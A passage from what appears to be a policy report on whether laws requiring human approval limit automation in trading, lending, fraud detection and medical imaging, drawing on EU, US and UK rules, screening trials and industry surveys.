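Software places orders on financial markets much faster than people could approve them, and neither the EU nor the US requires a person to approve each one. Under EU law, a firm that trades by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders, and must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. If an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch off until a member of staff turns it back on. US rules require brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. They don't mention a stop button, but blocking further orders once a broker reaches its limit has a similar effect.

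Limits matter more than approvals here, as the failure at the American firm Knight Capital showed in August 2012. Its faulty software sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. No team could have reviewed each order, but a working limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped most of them. The US rule on limits was already in force, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later fined Knight for breaking it.

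Conventional trading algorithms have placed orders without individual approval for decades, but few British firms plan to let AI agents do so. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, also reports that autonomous AI trading remains limited. No rule requires approval of each order for either technology, so such a rule can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that firms can test a fixed strategy more thoroughly than an agent that chooses its own steps.

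Fraud detection is more common. In 2024, 33% of the British firms used AI for it and another 31% expected to within three years. Speed explains this better than the AI Act does, since a shop needs an answer within seconds when a customer pays by card. If the software blocks a genuine payment, the customer can often confirm it by phone and try again. The Act leaves fraud detection out of its high-risk credit category, but that can't explain the British figures, because the Act isn't part of UK law and its high-risk duties haven't started even in the EU.

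The AI Act's exclusion also doesn't remove the GDPR's limits. If software freezes someone's account for weeks over suspected fraud, the effect may be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, as the Dutch authority found with Uber's suspensions of drivers.

### Credit in the United States and the EU

If the EU's restriction on refusals made by software alone strongly affected lenders, EU lenders should automate much less than American lenders, which federal law only requires to give reasons for refusals.

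American lenders can automate a great deal. Upstart, a lending platform, reported in 2024 that software handled about 90% of its loans without human involvement. But European lenders have automated refusals too, as the German fines over unexplained credit card refusals show.

These examples show that automated lending is possible under both systems, but not how much more common it is in the United States. Upstart's figure covers only loans it granted, and one company that specialises in automation can't represent a whole market. A fair comparison would use the share of refusals that similar lenders make without human involvement, for the same kind of loan. It would also have to allow for differences in credit data and in the risk of discrimination lawsuits.

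### How many medical devices work alone?

Regulation hasn't kept AI out of American medicine. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled devices by June 2026. The rate rose from two a year between 1995 and 2015 to 279 a year since 2023. These totals don't show how many of the devices work without a clinician.

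*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) classified 104 devices that the FDA authorised between May 2021 and April 2023:

| Level of autonomy | What the device does | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Gives information or a decision that the user must confirm or approve | 52% | 54 |
| Autonomous information | Supplies information, such as a measurement, for a clinician to use | 27% | 28 |
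| Autonomous decision | Supplies the decision for its task | 21% | 22 |

The last category includes devices that leave the diagnosis to a doctor. For example, a device whose only task is to flag scans with a suspected stroke makes an autonomous decision when it flags one, but a radiologist still reads the scan. Far fewer than 21% of the devices replace a doctor's diagnosis.

American device law doesn't require a person to confirm a device's results, so it was the makers who chose to make these devices assistive. The law may still have influenced that choice, because its rules can favour assistive devices. About 96% of all authorisations came through a route for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A company that copies an existing assistive device can use this route, while a company with a new autonomous use may have to provide more evidence, as the maker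 of the diabetic eye test did.

In surgery, robots' limited abilities probably hold back automation more than the law does. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that 86% of the surgical robots cleared by the FDA are at the lowest level of autonomy, where the surgeon keeps complete control. Only 6% can carry out a whole task under a surgeon's supervision.

Europe had 173 certified AI products for radiology in 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, which doesn't sort them by autonomy. The number of new products fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. The EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, so the cost of certification may have contributed to the fall. If it did, it would have held back assistive products as well as autonomous ones, and repealing human oversight rules wouldn't have helped.

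### Replacing one of two readers

Breast screening provides medicine's best evidence of what happens when software takes over part of a specialist's work. In many European programmes, two radiologists examine every mammogram. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend this double reading, but that a shortage of radiologists makes it hard to sustain in several countries.

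The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or reading with AI. The software rated each mammogram's risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk. The radiologists could also see the software's findings.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. False alarms didn't increase significantly, and the number of readings fell by 44%. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, this would mean about 140 more detected cancers and roughly 112,000 readings instead of 200,000.

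Some cancers would never harm the patient, so finding more of them isn't always a benefit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers the extra detections useful because most were small, invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Cancers found between screenings were also 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as an independent reader. The radiologists didn't see its results before giving their own, so it couldn't influence their first judgment. The researchers could then compare the cancers that different combinations of readers had found. If two radiologists found 500 cancers, the trial's results would imply these numbers for the alternatives:

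| Readers | Cancers found | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 500 | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 520 | 500 to 545 |
| AI alone | 490 | 465 to 520 |

Both alternatives met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. "AI alone" refers only to the first reading, because a conference of radiologists still discussed suspicious mammograms before calling a woman back. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for replacing one reader than for removing radiologists altogether.

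#### The rules that keep the readers

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that Germany's screening programme requires two independent radiologists. That rule would not allow the staffing in the MASAI trial, but a rule requiring one human reader would, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Much of the German mandate's effect on automation therefore comes from the number of radiologists it requires.

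American rules set qualifications for the physicians who interpret mammograms and require each report to name the interpreting physician. A clinic that let software write the final report alone couldn't meet that requirement. In the United States, only one physician usually reads each mammogram, so AI can't replace a second reader there as it can in Sweden.

Some European hospitals may soon be able to let software report on normal breast screens without direct review by a radiologist. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara obtained a certificate in September 2026 that allows its software to do this in 32 countries. The certificate lets Vara sell the product for that purpose but doesn't change the staffing rules of a national programme, so a hospital in Germany may have to keep two readers for a mammogram that the software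 could report alone elsewhere.

### Chest X-rays in the UK

The UK's rules on medical radiation are the clearest example of a law that forbids autonomy. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that a human must be the final signatory of each report. A British hospital therefore can't let software report a normal chest X-ray by itself, although the company Oxipit has EU certification for a product that does this.

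Hospitals have good reasons to want such software. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. The software often processes an image within minutes and can run through the night, so it compares well on speed with an overworked department.

How much work automation could save is less certain. In the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, software set up for autonomous use recognised more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. If a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays and 700 are normal, the software would clear between 196 and 469 of them and wrongly clear up to three of the 300 abnormal ones. Radiologists would still have to read more than half of the X-rays.

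The person who signs the report looks for abnormalities but also considers the patient's symptoms and history. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. Software that analyzes only the image can't take this into account. Nash and colleagues point out that experts haven't agreed on what "normal" means for patients with chronic disease or after an operation.

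The legal ban is an obstacle, because no hospital can lawfully try the arrangement in routine care. But lifting the ban wouldn't settle who is responsible for errors or whether patients would accept the reports. Counting how many hospitals adopt Oxipit's product in countries that allow it would show how much difference the ban makes.

### Other reasons to keep a person

Liability gives hospitals and companies a reason to keep a person involved in decisions even without an oversight law. Nash and colleagues note that the instructions for radiology software usually make the health professional responsible for all decisions. That rule makes little sense if no professional takes part, and it is unclear whether the manufacturer or the hospital would then be responsible. The maker of the autonomous diabetic eye test takes on liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*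 calls an exceptional arrangement.

Managers in finance face a similar problem. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems. A manager who may have to answer for an AI agent's payments has a good reason to insist that an employee approve them, although the FCA doesn't require approval for each payment.

Payment matters more in health. If an insurer pays for a radiologist's interpretation but not for the software's, a hospital loses income when it removes the radiologist. American billing codes now distinguish assistive, augmentative and autonomous services. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains that an assistive service doesn't reduce the physician's work. A hospital that buys one therefore has to pay for the software as well as the physician's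 time.

The diabetic eye test helps test these explanations because its maker has overcome most of the usual obstacles. The FDA authorised it to work without a specialist, insurers pay for it and the maker accepts liability. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* notes that other autonomous systems did not follow as quickly as might have been expected. Even the most widely used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit. That figure includes assistive devices, and a ban on autonomous decisions could not explain their low use.

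Patients' distrust may also keep doctors involved. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. People might become more willing to accept autonomous AI once they have used it, as many did with automatic payments. Distrust also makes a mandate's effect harder to measure. If voters want a doctor to read their scans, politicians may require it, and hospitals may provide it even without a law. A country with a strict mandate would then have little automation even if the mandate had no effect.

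As software improves, poor accuracy becomes less of a barrier to automation. The breast-screening results suggest that two human readers are no longer necessary for accuracy, whereas the chest X-ray software still leaves radiologists with most of the work. A mandate that makes no difference today because the software isn't good enough may become the main obstacle in a few years. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that a rule firms accept now will continue to have little effect on automation.

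### What happened when the law changed?

A change in the law can help separate the law's effect from these other reasons. Three recent changes in Europe are obvious candidates, but none has provided a clean test so far.

The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it riskier for lenders to rely heavily on a credit agency's score. If it reduced automation, German lenders should have refused fewer loans without human involvement afterwards. British lenders would be a useful comparison, because the ruling didn't bind UK courts. Researchers would need refusal records from before and after the judgment, and would have to allow for the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, which affected who could afford a loan. They would also have to check how employees made decisions, because a bank could respond to the judgment by adding someone who confirms every score.

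The UK moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, when it replaced its general ban on solely automated decisions with safeguards. If the old ban had held back many firms, some should now be planning to let software decide. The October survey found little sign of this, since no more than 9% of firms used or planned to use agents to approve outcomes for customers.

This is weak evidence that the ban didn't matter much. The survey appeared less than nine months after the change, and banks often need longer to redesign a lending process. The question was also about AI agents, so the answers may not cover older scoring models that already refuse loans automatically. The reform doesn't help hospitals much either, because the ban still applies to many decisions based on health data.

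The AI Act's delay is even harder to interpret. A rise in automated lending before the credit-scoring duties start in December 2027 could mean that the duties would have held banks back, or that suppliers were hurrying to benefit from the exemption for older systems. Banks that expect to use a system for ten years may prepare for the duties as if there had been no delay.

None of the British surveys or breast-screening trials isolates the effect of an oversight mandate. The surveys cover firms' practices and concerns, while the trials compare ways of reading mammograms. To measure the law's effect, a study would have to follow similar organisations under different rules, such as hospitals in several countries that buy the same certified software.

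### Delayed benefits and missing checks

The case against the mandates is strongest where a shortage of staff already harms patients. If 330,000 X-rays are waiting for a report, requiring a signature on each normal one takes time that radiologists could spend on someone with cancer. Germany's requirement for two readers also takes up radiologists' time, and the Swedish trials suggest that one of the two could do other work without more cancers being missed.

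AI agents create the same problem in finance. An agent that prepares a loan file may take hundreds of small steps, and approving each one would use up the time the agent saves. At the Bank of England's roundtables, several participants wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do, as trading firms already do.

The case for the mandates starts with evidence that some firms neglect checks on AI when they have more freedom. In the 2026 survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had company-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* adds that, according to the FCA, some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who would deal with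 problems. Firms that neglect checks on their own systems might also neglect checks that mainly protect their customers.

In the earlier loan example, even a well-run bank might drop its review because it spent €4,000 to gain €3,000. If each of the ten wrongly refused applicants would otherwise lose €500 by borrowing elsewhere on worse terms, the review is worth €8,000 to the bank and the applicants together. A mandate then keeps a worthwhile check that the bank wouldn't pay for voluntarily. But the mandate's value depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If the employee finds only three mistakes, the total benefit is €2,400 and the mandate wastes money.

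A mandate can also fail to protect human review. California's older requirement that a licensed professional make medical refusals barely slowed Cigna's software and didn't give patients a real review. The FCA now tells firms to maintain meaningful oversight and not treat it as a box-ticking exercise, which suggests it sees the same risk in finance.

The two positions conflict less if lawmakers can choose a less labour-intensive form of oversight. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could report a random sample of the X-rays that software has cleared. If the software clears 47,000 X-rays and radiologists read a tenth of them, they still avoid more than 42,000 readings. At the error rate in the earlier example, the software would have wrongly cleared up to 300 abnormal X-rays, and the sample would include about 30 of them. That would be enough for radiologists to notice if the error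 rate doubled, but about 270 patients would still have a wrong report that no radiologist had checked.
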